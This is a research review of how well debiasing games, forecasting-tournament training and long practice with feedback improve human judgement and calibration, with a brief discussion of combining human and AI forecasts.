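The most thoroughly studied Sirius game is "Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes", a detective story in three levels. Symborski, Barton and colleagues describe it in *Missing* (2014). The player is a neighbour of Terry Hughes, who hasn't been heard from for a day. After an opening film that hints at foul play, Terry's brother asks the player to search her flat.

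Some objects in the flat, such as a red smear on the refrigerator, fit a kidnapping. Others, such as a gap in a row of suitcases, fit the idea that Terry planned to leave. Some, such as dry cleaning on a doorknob, aren't evidence for either. The software records which objects the player examines and which evidence she treats as most important. At this stage, nobody has told her that the game is about biases, so she has no reason to guard against them.

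Later, a character called Stephanie is abrupt and vague on the phone. Another character asks the player whether Stephanie is an evasive person. The player can say yes, or say that something in Stephanie's situation might explain the call.

After the level, a review begins with short films in which an expert defines each bias. The player then says how biased she thinks her own choices were, and how she compares with the average player, which gives the designers a measure of her bias blind spot. After she answers, the review reminds her of each scene and what she did, tells her whether her answer showed bias, and suggests a strategy. For the search, the suggested strategy is to consider other explanations for the disappearance and look for evidence that would support them. For the phone call, it is to think about how most people would behave in Stephanie's position.

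The review also includes a true story about each bias, such as the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The stories are meant to help players recognise the same mistake in a different setting, since people often fail to apply a strategy they learned from a single example.

Finally, the player practises on new problems and gets immediate feedback. In one type of problem, a baker uses margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, the cake turns out well, and she wants to know whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar and keep everything else the same. Baking another cake with honey is tempting, but it would not show whether the honey made the difference.

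### Game against video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested "Missing" and its sequel, which covers the other three biases. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the games. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play the game once, which took about an hour, or to watch a half-hour training video about the same biases. Everyone took three tests with different questions: one beforehand, one immediately afterwards and one online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

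In the first experiment, 243 people completed the laboratory session and 196 completed the later test. In the second, the numbers were 238 and 192. The table shows how much bias fell from the first test, in standard deviations of the individual changes:

| | Game: at once | Game: later | Video: at once | Video: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (8 weeks)** | | | | |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
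| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| All three | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| **Second experiment (12 weeks)** | | | | |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| All three | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These are large effects for a single session. The first game cut bias scores by 46% immediately and 35% after eight weeks, while the video cut them by 19% and 20%. In the second experiment, the game cut them by 32% immediately and 24% later, compared with 26% and 19% for the video.

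The experiments had no untrained group, so some of each drop may have come from taking a similar test before. This does not affect the comparison between the game and the video, because both groups took the same tests. Based on the reported statistics, the first game's advantage over the video was about 1.1 standard deviations immediately after training and 0.5 eight weeks later. The second game's advantage was about 0.5 and then 0.3, though the 0.3 could have been due to chance. *The Use of Theory in Designing a Serious Game* (Barton, Symborski and colleagues, 2016) reports the second game's advantages as 0.24 and 0.14, but it appears to use a formula meant for comparing a group with itself, which roughly halves the result here.

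The reason the games did better is less clear. Morewedge and colleagues suggest personal feedback and practice, but the games also lasted twice as long and taught rules of logic and statistics. Length may not have mattered much, because half of the players in the first experiment played only the first of three levels, and their overall bias fell about as much as that of players who finished all three. Showing players a score, which makes these exercises feel like games, made no detectable difference either. The first experiment had only about 80 people on each side of such comparisons, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but the score may still be one of the less important parts of the games.

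Knowing about the biases was not enough for people to avoid them. Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could identify each bias in a short description. In the first experiment, scores on this test rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 for people who watched the video and from 36 to 59 for people who played the game. The video group was therefore better than the game group at naming the biases but worse at avoiding them. In the second experiment, the video again taught people more about the biases, but this time it reduced them nearly as much as the game did.

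### How close the tests were to the games

Morewedge and colleagues built their tests from standard psychological problems, and the games used some of the same kinds of problem. In the second game, the practice questions also copied the format of the decisions players had just made. A player who did well on the test might therefore have learned to recognise a type of puzzle.

The first experiment offers a partial check. Its confirmation bias test included six kinds of problem, and the game taught only three of them. One was the cake problem. In another, players learned to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by looking for cases of P without Q. In the third, they learned to find out whether someone is an extravert by asking questions that might reveal an introvert. Problems that the game did not teach included judging whether two things tend to occur together.

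Straight after the game, players had improved by 0.78 standard deviations on the kinds of problem they had practised and by 0.79 on the others. Eight weeks later, the improvements were 0.24 and 0.65. This is good evidence that the gains were not confined to familiar problems, but oddly, they lasted better on the problems the game had not taught, and Morewedge and colleagues do not explain why. They do not report separate results for the two sets of problems for people who watched the video, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain on unfamiliar problems came from the game rather than from repeating the test. The transfer is also fairly near, because all six kinds are short problems about the same bias.

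#### Tests that count errors in one direction

The first experiment's scoring is a more serious limitation. On each question, explaining someone's behaviour by personality counted towards a higher bias score. A player who had learned to blame the situation every time would have received a perfect score, even though personality is sometimes the right explanation. The blind spot questions have the same weakness, since a player could do well by always saying that she was as biased as everyone else. Someone who had just had an hour's training might reasonably think she was now less biased than most people, but she would get a worse score for saying so.

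The second game's advice could lead players to overcorrect. In one scene, Terry says she spends about 30 hours a month on Facebook on her phone, and the player estimates the figure for the average user. The true figure was 11 hours, so players who stay close to 30 guess too high. Barton and colleagues say the game teaches players to move further from an anchor like this than they think they should. That helps if people usually move too little, but it would hurt anyone who already moves far enough.

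In another scene, 70% of the tenants in a building use a cheap gym, 10% use an expensive one, and the rest stay at home. A new tenant, Mary, is well dressed and loves museums. The game teaches that she has probably joined the cheap gym, because so many more people do. That answer would be wrong if her description fitted members of the expensive gym more than seven times as often as members of the cheap one. Players who had learned to ignore descriptions, instead of considering them along with the numbers, would not notice such a case.

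The essay *To improve Rationality, create Situations* raises this problem about exercises whose designer has decided beforehand which mistake the player will make. A test could separate the two kinds of learning by including questions on which the supposedly biased answer is correct.

#### An independent test

The US government also had independent researchers evaluate "Missing", using a test that the game's developers had not written. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the Educational Testing Service, which develops the SAT, built the test for Sirius. Symborski and colleagues report results for 112 university students and 59 intelligence analysts, whom the evaluators randomly assigned to the game or a video.

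Immediately after the game, errors fell by 25% among students and 27% among analysts, or about 1.1 standard deviations in each group. The game reduced errors more than the video did in both groups. Among students who returned eight weeks later, errors were still down 28%, compared with 29% immediately after the game, and the game still outperformed the video. Only 11 of the 29 analysts who played the game returned, so their later results are weak evidence.

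These gains were smaller than the 46% reduction in Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, as one would expect from a test less closely tied to the game. But the participants also differed, and percentages from different tests may not be comparable. More importantly, the game beat the video on a test its developers did not control.

Gertner and colleagues gave each of the independent test's two versions to more than 2,000 US adults. For five of the six biases, people's results on different tasks meant to measure the same bias were only weakly correlated. For example, someone who favoured confirming evidence on one task was not much more likely than anyone else to do so on another. "Confirmation bias" may therefore be several separate mistakes rather than a single habit that a game can break.

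General training could still work. Advice to consider other explanations could help with several unrelated mistakes, and the gains on unfamiliar problems in Morewedge and colleagues' experiment suggest that it did. But researchers cannot assume that a gain on one task will carry over to another, even when both tasks are named after the same bias.

### A rival game

A different Sirius team built MACBETH ("Mitigating Analyst Cognitive Bias by Eliminating Task Heuristics"). Players try to prevent a series of terrorist attacks by gathering and assessing intelligence (Dunbar, 2017), which is much closer to an analyst's job than searching for a missing neighbour. The game mainly targets confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error.

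*Implicit and explicit training in the mitigation of cognitive bias* reports an experiment in which 703 people either played MACBETH or watched a video about the two biases. The game reduced bias more than the video when it included explicit training about the biases and people played it repeatedly. This fits the earlier evidence that people need clear advice as well as experience of their mistakes. It differs from the result for "Missing", which reduced bias more than its video after a single session, but "Missing" always included explicit lessons. Dunbar also describes two experiments on feedback in MACBETH. One compared immediate with delayed feedback, and the other compared feedback from the computer with feedback from a human partner.

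Other comparisons have been less one-sided. In *Testing the Power of Game Lessons* (2017), another game outperformed a training video on two biases immediately after training, but on only one of them eight weeks later. Games seem to work better than videos, but their advantage varies with the game and the bias, and some of it fades.

### A business case with no warning

In all these experiments, people knew they were taking a test, and most had just spent an hour hearing about biases. Some psychologists have argued that people can correct their biases when prompted, but that training will fail in ordinary life, where there are no reminders. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to answer this objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*.

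Researchers offered the game "Missing" to graduate business students at HEC Paris as free training in managerial decision-making. In one of their ordinary courses, the same students had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Different staff ran the training and the course, and nobody mentioned a connection between them.

In the case, each student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a definite cost, and racing looks attractive unless the engine is likely to fail. Students get one graph of the temperatures at which engines failed in past races, which suggests no clear pattern by itself, and another of the temperatures in races without a failure. They have to compare the two to see that failure is nearly certain at today's low temperature. Students who look only for support for racing will probably miss the danger. The exercise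 is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

Racing was the wrong choice, but 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the game chose it, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to 25. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports in its published abstract that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the abstract on the journal's website gives 19%, which matches the percentages above.

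#### Who played first

Sellier and colleagues let students choose a session from a 20-day schedule instead of assigning them to groups at random. Students whose session came before the case formed the trained group. The untrained group was those with later sessions, plus 22 who signed up but never came. If more careful students tended to choose early sessions, the trained group would have done better even if the game had no effect.

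The trained students averaged 2.44 on a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer, compared with 2.18 for the other students. The game may have caused this, or the two groups may have differed from the start. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores, grades, sex, work experience and English, and the effect of training remained.

The researchers also compared students who played just before the case with students who played just after it, since these should be more alike. Among those who played within three days of the case, 48% of trained students chose to race, compared with 73% of untrained students. Within one day, the figures were 50% and 86%. If a difference in carefulness between early and late students explained the gap, it should have shrunk as the dates got closer together, but it grew. This is reassuring, but the samples were small, and the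 percentages imply that the narrowest comparison included only 14 untrained students.

Another problem is that the overall result partly compares students in different classes, and the statistical models do not adjust for degree programme. The comparison crosses classes because 57 of the trained students received the case at least 43 days after the game. The game sessions all took place within 20 days, so by then their classmates had also played, apart from any who had missed their session. The comparisons within a few days avoid this problem because they exclude those 57 students.

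The only evidence on how long the effect lasted comes from the same 57 students, who had played six weeks before the case. 63% of them chose to race, compared with 57% of students who had played within 11 days of the case. Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect was no weaker after the longer delay, but the group was too small to rule out a substantial decline, or even to show that these students did better than students who had never played.

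#### Better reasoning or more caution

Students also explained their decisions in writing. On average, trained students gave 1.45 arguments for racing and untrained students gave 2.07. Trained students gave slightly more arguments against racing, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. They were also no more likely to discuss temperature, which was the key to the problem. Sellier and colleagues believe the game made students less inclined to look for support for racing. They acknowledge that students may instead have decided first and thought of their reasons afterwards.

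Another possibility is that the game made students more cautious. Withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the right one, so we can't tell from this case whether students reasoned better or were just more cautious. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule out caution by adjusting for how confident students were in their decisions, and training still had an effect, though it was barely statistically significant. But confidence is a poor measure of caution, because a cautious student may be confident that withdrawing is right. A better check would be to add a second case with the same attractive payoffs, but in which comparing the graphs showed that the engine was safe. Students who had learned to examine the evidence would race, while those who had only become more cautious would withdraw again.

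This one case is promising evidence of far transfer, in which training carries over to an unfamiliar problem. The students went from a detective game to a business decision with a different structure, sometimes weeks later, without being told that the lesson applied. The decision was further removed from the training than the tests in the other Sirius experiments described here. But it was a single yes-or-no decision in a classroom, about an imaginary race, and it tested one bias that the game had explicitly taught. It doesn't show that the students made better decisions at work.

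### An automated tutor for planning

Whereas the Sirius games start from errors that psychologists have named, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, started from the best strategy for a task and taught people to follow it. In their task, a player chooses a route through a network of points that each hide a gain or a loss. She can pay to see what a point holds before she sets off, so she has to decide which points are worth inspecting and when to stop.

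In one version, the first few steps give little information about where a route will end up, and the largest gains and losses are at the end. Players therefore do best by inspecting the possible destinations first, but people tend to plan forwards from the next step. The researchers computed the best strategy and built a tutor that gave feedback on each choice of what to inspect. The tutor made players wait after a poor choice, so they learned about mistakes in their planning as they made them, before they knew how the route would turn out.

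People who practised with the tutor improved more than people trained by conventional methods. The benefit lasted and carried over to a harder version of the task. The approach also worked in a second environment with a very different pattern of rewards.

This kind of feedback avoids the main weakness of the Sirius tests, because players can't do well by always inspecting more or always inspecting less. Inspecting too much costs money, and inspecting too little leads to bad routes. But the tutor depends on a complete mathematical description of the task, which the researchers use to calculate the value of inspecting each point. Nobody has such a description of a business decision or an intelligence report. Testing players on a harder version of the same task also measures only fairly near transfer.

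### Games against misinformation

Games about fake news have provided the most direct tests of whether players develop better judgement or just become more distrustful in general. In "Bad News", one of the best known, players act as someone who spreads misinformation and learn the usual techniques, such as stirring up emotion or inventing conspiracies. The idea is that people who have used these techniques will recognise them later. In many experiments, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before.

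That result does not show that they could tell fake news from real news. Consider a hypothetical player who believes 60% of true headlines and 30% of fake ones before the game, and 47% and 20% after it. She believes a third fewer fakes, but she also rejects many more true stories. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, she has become harder to convince, and her ability to tell the two apart is almost unchanged.

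*Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of "Bad News" and a similar game, "Go Viral!". It measured how well people's ratings separate true from fake items, regardless of how trusting people are overall. One way to express this is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players had mostly become more inclined to call everything false.

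In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) responded by adding exercises in which players judged news items and learned whether they were right. They found that this did improve people's ability to tell true from false. This makes sense because a game that shows only manipulation never corrects a player who distrusts everything, while an exercise that includes true items shows her when she has been too suspicious. The Sirius games could use the same method by including some scenes in which the suspicious red smear really is blood or Stephanie really is evasive.

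### Retention and transfer across studies

*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviews studies that tested whether the effects of training against biases lasted at least two weeks or carried over to different tasks and settings. Only 12 studies met the review's standards, and 11 of them used games. All 12 examined retention, and most of the studies of games found that some of the benefit lasted. Only one of the 12 examined transfer to a different setting. The review concludes that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves people's decisions in real life.

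The imbalance exists partly because retention is easier to measure. Researchers can test it by emailing participants a link to another set of questions, but to measure whether people make better decisions at work, they need a way to tell which decisions were good. In 2016, Gertner and colleagues suggested comparing scores on the Sirius test with supervisors' ratings and with counts of the errors people make in their jobs. A strong correlation would make a lower bias score more meaningful, but researchers would still need to compare trained and untrained employees to find out whether the games improved anyone's work.

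## Forecasting tournaments

Participants in a forecasting tournament predict only whether events will happen by a given date, so the organisers can score judgements against outcomes instead of having to decide which were good. When the organisers assign training at random, the tournament is also an experiment on judgement that lasts for months instead of an afternoon.

The Good Judgment Project ran the best-known experiment of this kind while competing against other university teams in tournaments that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In all four years, people who took its training module, which lasted an hour or less, were more accurate than untrained people by a modest 6% to 12%. Teamwork made a bigger difference, and the project's most accurate forecasters owed much of their record to selection.

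### Real questions, scored every day

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, of whom 653 traded in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and 1,593 stated probabilities. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of training or to none. They also assigned them to work alone, work alone but see others' forecasts, join a team or trade in a market.

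*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes how IARPA chose questions with clear criteria for the answer and left out events it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for more than three months on average, and people could change their forecasts at any time.

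The project used an older form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gap between forecast and result for every possible outcome and so runs from 0 to 2. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it didn't. Always saying 50% on questions with two outcomes would give a score of 0.5. Each forecast counted for every day until the person changed it, so people did best by being right early and responding quickly to news. People could choose which questions to answer, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty by comparing each score with other people's scores on the same question.

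### An hour of training

The main module taught people to start with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in them. It also taught them to average estimates from different sources, use statistical models where they could, and watch for biases such as overconfidence. In a small calibration exercise, people answered questions, stated their confidence and learned how accurate they had been. From the third year, the module also covered politics, such as who holds power and what they want.

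A question from the first year shows how a comparison class works. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the probability that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best forecasters started at about 20%, because such clashes had happened in roughly a fifth of earlier four-month periods. They lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A sound method can score badly on a single question, so the researchers needed many questions to test it.

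The table shows the results for people who worked alone and attempted more than 30 questions in a year:

| Year | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

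Measured in standard deviations between forecasters, the gain after adjustment for difficulty was about 0.5 in the first two years and about 0.3 in the last two. Many of the laboratory effects were similar in size, but this gain lasted much longer. Moore and colleagues found that the reduction in overconfidence lasted throughout the forecasting year. Forecasters could reread the first modules, which may explain part of this persistence. The football forecasting study also found modest gains, but it had to rely on matching, whereas the Good Judgment Project assigned training at random.

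Each group in the first year began with about 177 people on average. Although people were assigned at random, the 30-question minimum seems to have excluded more trained people than untrained ones. Those who completed a module and then answered over 30 questions may have been unusually diligent. But Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit when they analysed almost everyone who stated probabilities that year, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole gain.

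People who returned for another year usually stayed in the same group, so the later years are not fully independent tests of the training. Among newcomers, who provide a cleaner comparison, training improved scores by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all three are.

The untrained people also did nothing in place of the training, unlike the students who did an unrelated task in Stone and Opel's experiment. Training may therefore have helped partly by making people feel they should take the task seriously. In the fourth year, however, trained people reported spending no more time on forecasting than untrained people, about four hours a week.

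#### What the training changed

Moore and colleagues compared people's confidence with how often the outcome they considered most likely actually happened. Their data cover three years and 494,552 forecasts:

| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
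| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and about two-thirds of that change came from lower confidence. Overconfidence fell by almost as much in teams, but that drop could have been due to chance.

Lower confidence can explain very little of the improvement in Brier scores, although the result resembles those of the calibration experiments. If training had done nothing except lower every forecaster's confidence by 2.3 points, their scores would have improved by about 0.003, but they improved by between 0.02 and 0.05. Mellers and colleagues found clear gains in discrimination in both of the years they studied. The evidence that calibration improved was weaker, though still statistically significant.

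This fits Stone and Opel's results, because the module offered both feedback on confidence and ways to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box when explaining a forecast to show which part of the training they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes were the most accurate. The lessons on politics had no detectable link with accuracy. But people chose when to use each method, and comparison classes may be easier to find for predictable events.

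Trained people also revised their forecasts more often. In the third year they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained people. The researchers' estimates imply that this extra attention accounted for about a sixth of the benefit of training in the first year and a fifth in the third. They found no clear effect of this kind in the other two years.

#### Less noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides up the gains in another way. In this model, bias means consistently rating events as too likely or too unlikely. Information is how much a person's forecasts reflect evidence that predicts the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as the effect of a forecaster's mood.

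Noise can produce overconfidence by itself. Suppose every event has an even chance of happening, but a forecaster says 40% or 60% depending on her mood. She is always 60% confident in the outcome she favours, but she is right only half the time. Noise also weakens discrimination, because events with quite different chances get the same forecast.

*Bias, Information, Noise* reports that noise reduction played a surprisingly large part in the project's gains. In a pre-publication interview quoted by the blog Commoncog, Satopää said that training, teamwork and grouping top forecasters together all reduced noise, but only teamwork reduced bias. Training also did not increase information. These conclusions depend on the statistical model, but they could explain how an hour's training improved discrimination without teaching people much about world affairs.

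If training mainly reduces noise, it is less useful to an AI developer than the accuracy gains suggest, because the developer can also reduce noise by averaging several raters' judgements. Averaging does not remove the errors that raters share.

### Practice without training

Everyone in the project, including people with no training, received Brier scores and could see a ranking. The tournaments therefore measured what training adds to scored practice. They had no group that forecast without feedback, so they couldn't directly measure the effect of the practice itself.

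The indirect evidence suggests that years of scored forecasting do not greatly improve people's judgement. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters in their second or third year were no better calibrated than those in their first. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both had an average Brier score of 0.39. In the third, the veterans did slightly worse, at 0.36 against 0.33. Veterans had chosen to return and may have picked different questions, but a large improvement should still have been visible.

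Slow and noisy feedback may be the reason. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants saw their results after each session of 200 questions. In the tournament's second year, the average person answered 65 questions, and each took months to settle. With so few answers, an untrained forecaster who was four points overconfident would have found it very hard to notice from her own record.

The forecasters were also well calibrated from the beginning. Even those who worked alone without training were only about four points overconfident, compared with an average of nine in a review of earlier studies. Moore and colleagues cannot explain the difference. The forecasters were older and better educated than the usual student volunteers, but age and education only weakly predicted accuracy within the tournament. The forecasting website also made people assign a probability to every possible outcome,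 which had improved calibration in earlier research.

When people claimed to be certain, they were right only 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they were 95% confident. This overconfidence was worst soon after a question opened. People's ratings of their own expertise on a question were also not strongly related to their accuracy.

### Teams

Teams had up to 25 members in the first year and 15 in the second. Members met only online, where they shared news, explained their reasoning and criticised each other's forecasts, but each person still gave an individual forecast. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, at different points in the life of questions that stayed open for at least a month:

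| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training improved scores by 0.03 or 0.04, and working in teams improved them by 0.07 or 0.08. Teamwork helped even more in the last week, after members had time to gather evidence. By then, training made no difference within teams.

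The comparison slightly favours teams, because their members were also taught how to work together. But it is useful evidence on AISI's question of whether raters should discuss their choices before recording them. In this tournament, discussion helped much more often than it hurt. In the first year, people who could see others' forecasts but not discuss them did better than people who couldn't see them, but worse than teams. Moore and colleagues suspect that the teams worked well because their members were strangers whose only goal was accuracy, so they didn't have to keep colleagues happy.

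### Superforecasters

At the end of each year, the project moved its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. The first group had 60 people, in five teams of 12. They then beat every other group by a wide margin.

The superforecasters did no worse the year after they were chosen. Luck alone can't explain this, because some of the best scores in any one year are lucky, so a group chosen for its scores should normally do less well the next year. The superforecasters' probabilities were also precise. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that rounding these probabilities to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, so the difference between, say, 63% and 60% carried information.

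The superforecasters' record doesn't show that training made them so accurate. The Good Judgment Project chose the five best forecasters from each of its 12 groups in the first year, and four of those groups had received neither training module, so 20 of the original 60 superforecasters reached the top without training. Because the project took the same number from every group, the proportion of superforecasters who had been trained also can't show whether training improved anyone's chances of being chosen.

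Superforecasters differed from other people in several ways unrelated to the module. They shared many traits with other good forecasters, who tended to score higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge and to be more willing to consider evidence against their own views. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) likewise found that ability, open-mindedness, training, teamwork and frequent updating all predicted accuracy. Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of ordinary teams. In the second year they answered an average of 95 questions and made 7.8 forecasts on each, about 740 in all. Members of ordinary teams averaged 61 questions and 1.6 forecasts on each, just under 100 in all.

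The elite teams may have improved the superforecasters further, but the project moved all 60 into them at once and kept no group of equally good forecasters working alone, so nobody can separate what they gained from each other from the ability they brought. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". An organisation that wants people like them would probably gain more from testing many candidates and keeping the best than from putting everyone through the module. But the module seems to help people of different abilities. After the first year, the researchers found no sign that its benefit depended on scores in tests of reasoning and numeracy.

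### Combining the forecasts

The project's victory over its rivals is even weaker evidence for training, because IARPA scored each team on a combined forecast. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the win to training, teams, markets, the superforecasters, and the algorithms that combined the forecasts.

The best algorithm averaged people's log odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then usually made the result more extreme. Suppose three people each give an event a 70% chance, or odds of about 2.3 to one. If they all relied on the same article, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. If each had independent evidence, and the event had seemed 50% likely beforehand, multiplying their odds would give about 93%. Real forecasters fall somewhere between these cases, so the algorithm raised the average odds to a power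 estimated from past questions. A power of one leaves the forecast at 70%, two gives about 84%, and three gives about 93%.

The method beat a simple average of untrained forecasters by up to 60%, according to Mellers and colleagues' 2019 chapter. That figure includes the effects of training, teams, selection and the algorithm, but it is still several times the gain from training alone.

### Applying the results elsewhere

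The forecasters were volunteers. Nearly all had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. They completed about two hours of tests and exercises before they could start, and most then spent several hours a week on the tournament for $150 to $250 a year. Only 7% dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second. Raters paid by the item have much less reason to look up comparison classes or return to an earlier answer, so the same module might help them less, but it might help them more if they start with worse habits.

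The results also cover only questions whose answers were beyond dispute, usually within a year. The tournaments didn't test whether training improves judgements about which argument is sounder or which policy is wiser, and the comparison between superforecasters and "superjudges" is weakest for these judgements. The advice to look up how often something has happened works very well for forecasting clashes at sea, but a rater checking a mathematical proof may have no useful set of past cases.

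The project also ended before forecasters could ask a language model for a probability. Training now has to do more than make people better than untrained forecasters, because they may be adding their judgement to a forecast that an AI system can produce cheaply. A person who is less accurate than the AI system can still improve its forecast if she makes different mistakes. For questions with two outcomes, averaging two forecasts gives a Brier score equal to the average of their separate scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between the forecasts.

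Suppose an AI system scores 0.10 and a person scores 0.12, on the scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25. Averaging their forecasts beats the AI alone only if the two typically differ by more than 20 percentage points. If training improves the person's score to 0.11, a typical difference of 14 points is enough. But if training improved the person's score by making her agree with the AI, the averaged forecast could be no better than before. An experiment on training people to work with AI should therefore score both the person's own forecast and the combined one.

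## Observations of people who practise with feedback

Some people, such as expert bridge players and weather forecasters, get feedback on their judgements for decades, far longer than any experiment or tournament has lasted. Many of them are very well calibrated, but this may be because of practice or because well-calibrated people are more likely to take up the work and stay in it. The same uncertainty applies to courses that employers run for their staff and to reports from people who train themselves.

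### Bridge players

In bridge, two pairs of players bid against each other in an auction. One member of the winning pair, the declarer, then has to take at least the number of tricks set by the winning bid, which players call making the contract. Bidding too high loses points, so players constantly have to judge how likely a contract is to succeed, and they find out within minutes whether it did.

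Keren (1987), in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, asked players how likely they thought each contract was to succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, and the amateurs were overconfident.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the study with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. After each auction, players privately wrote down the chance that the declarer would make the contract, which produced 2,318 forecasts. Contracts they called certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time, while those they called impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, but much too extreme.

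Players' errors were about the same size whether or not they were paid for accuracy. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players could each win up to 200 złoty (about €46), depending on their Brier scores. At the other two, three players each won 100 złoty however accurate they were. This is weak evidence about effort, because the prizes were small and the tournaments being compared used different hands.

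The amateurs in Keren's study had seen the result of every contract they had played, so frequent practice with quick, clear outcomes is not enough to make someone well calibrated. The experts had probably played many more hands and studied them harder. But they had also become experts partly because they were good at judging contracts. A player who keeps bidding too high loses tournaments, so she would not have been in the expert group however long she practised.

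The experts' good calibration is surprising because they had little practice at stating probabilities. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that bridge players rarely make such forecasts explicitly and never say them aloud before the hand is over. The experts may have learned to judge contracts by bidding on them, without anyone scoring their confidence.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters state probabilities as part of their job. The US National Weather Service has included the chance of rain in its public forecasts since 1965, and forecasters soon find out whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

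An earlier report by the same researchers, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973), describes in more detail an experiment in which four experienced forecasters in Denver predicted high and low temperatures over several months. Two gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the temperature. The other two used ranges of a fixed width, centred on their best guess, and stated the chance that each would contain the temperature.

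| Type of range | Forecasts | Average stated chance | Share containing the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster chooses the width | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Forecaster chooses the width | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed at 5°F | 122 | 60% | 46% |
| Fixed at 9°F | 122 | 80% | 66% |

Chance could explain the first pair's small departures from perfect calibration. The second pair were overconfident by 14 percentage points on both widths, which is too much for chance to explain. With only two people using each method, the difference between the pairs may have come from the people rather than the methods. Either way, years of stating the chance of rain did not guarantee good calibration when forecasters had to express their uncertainty about temperature in an unfamiliar form.

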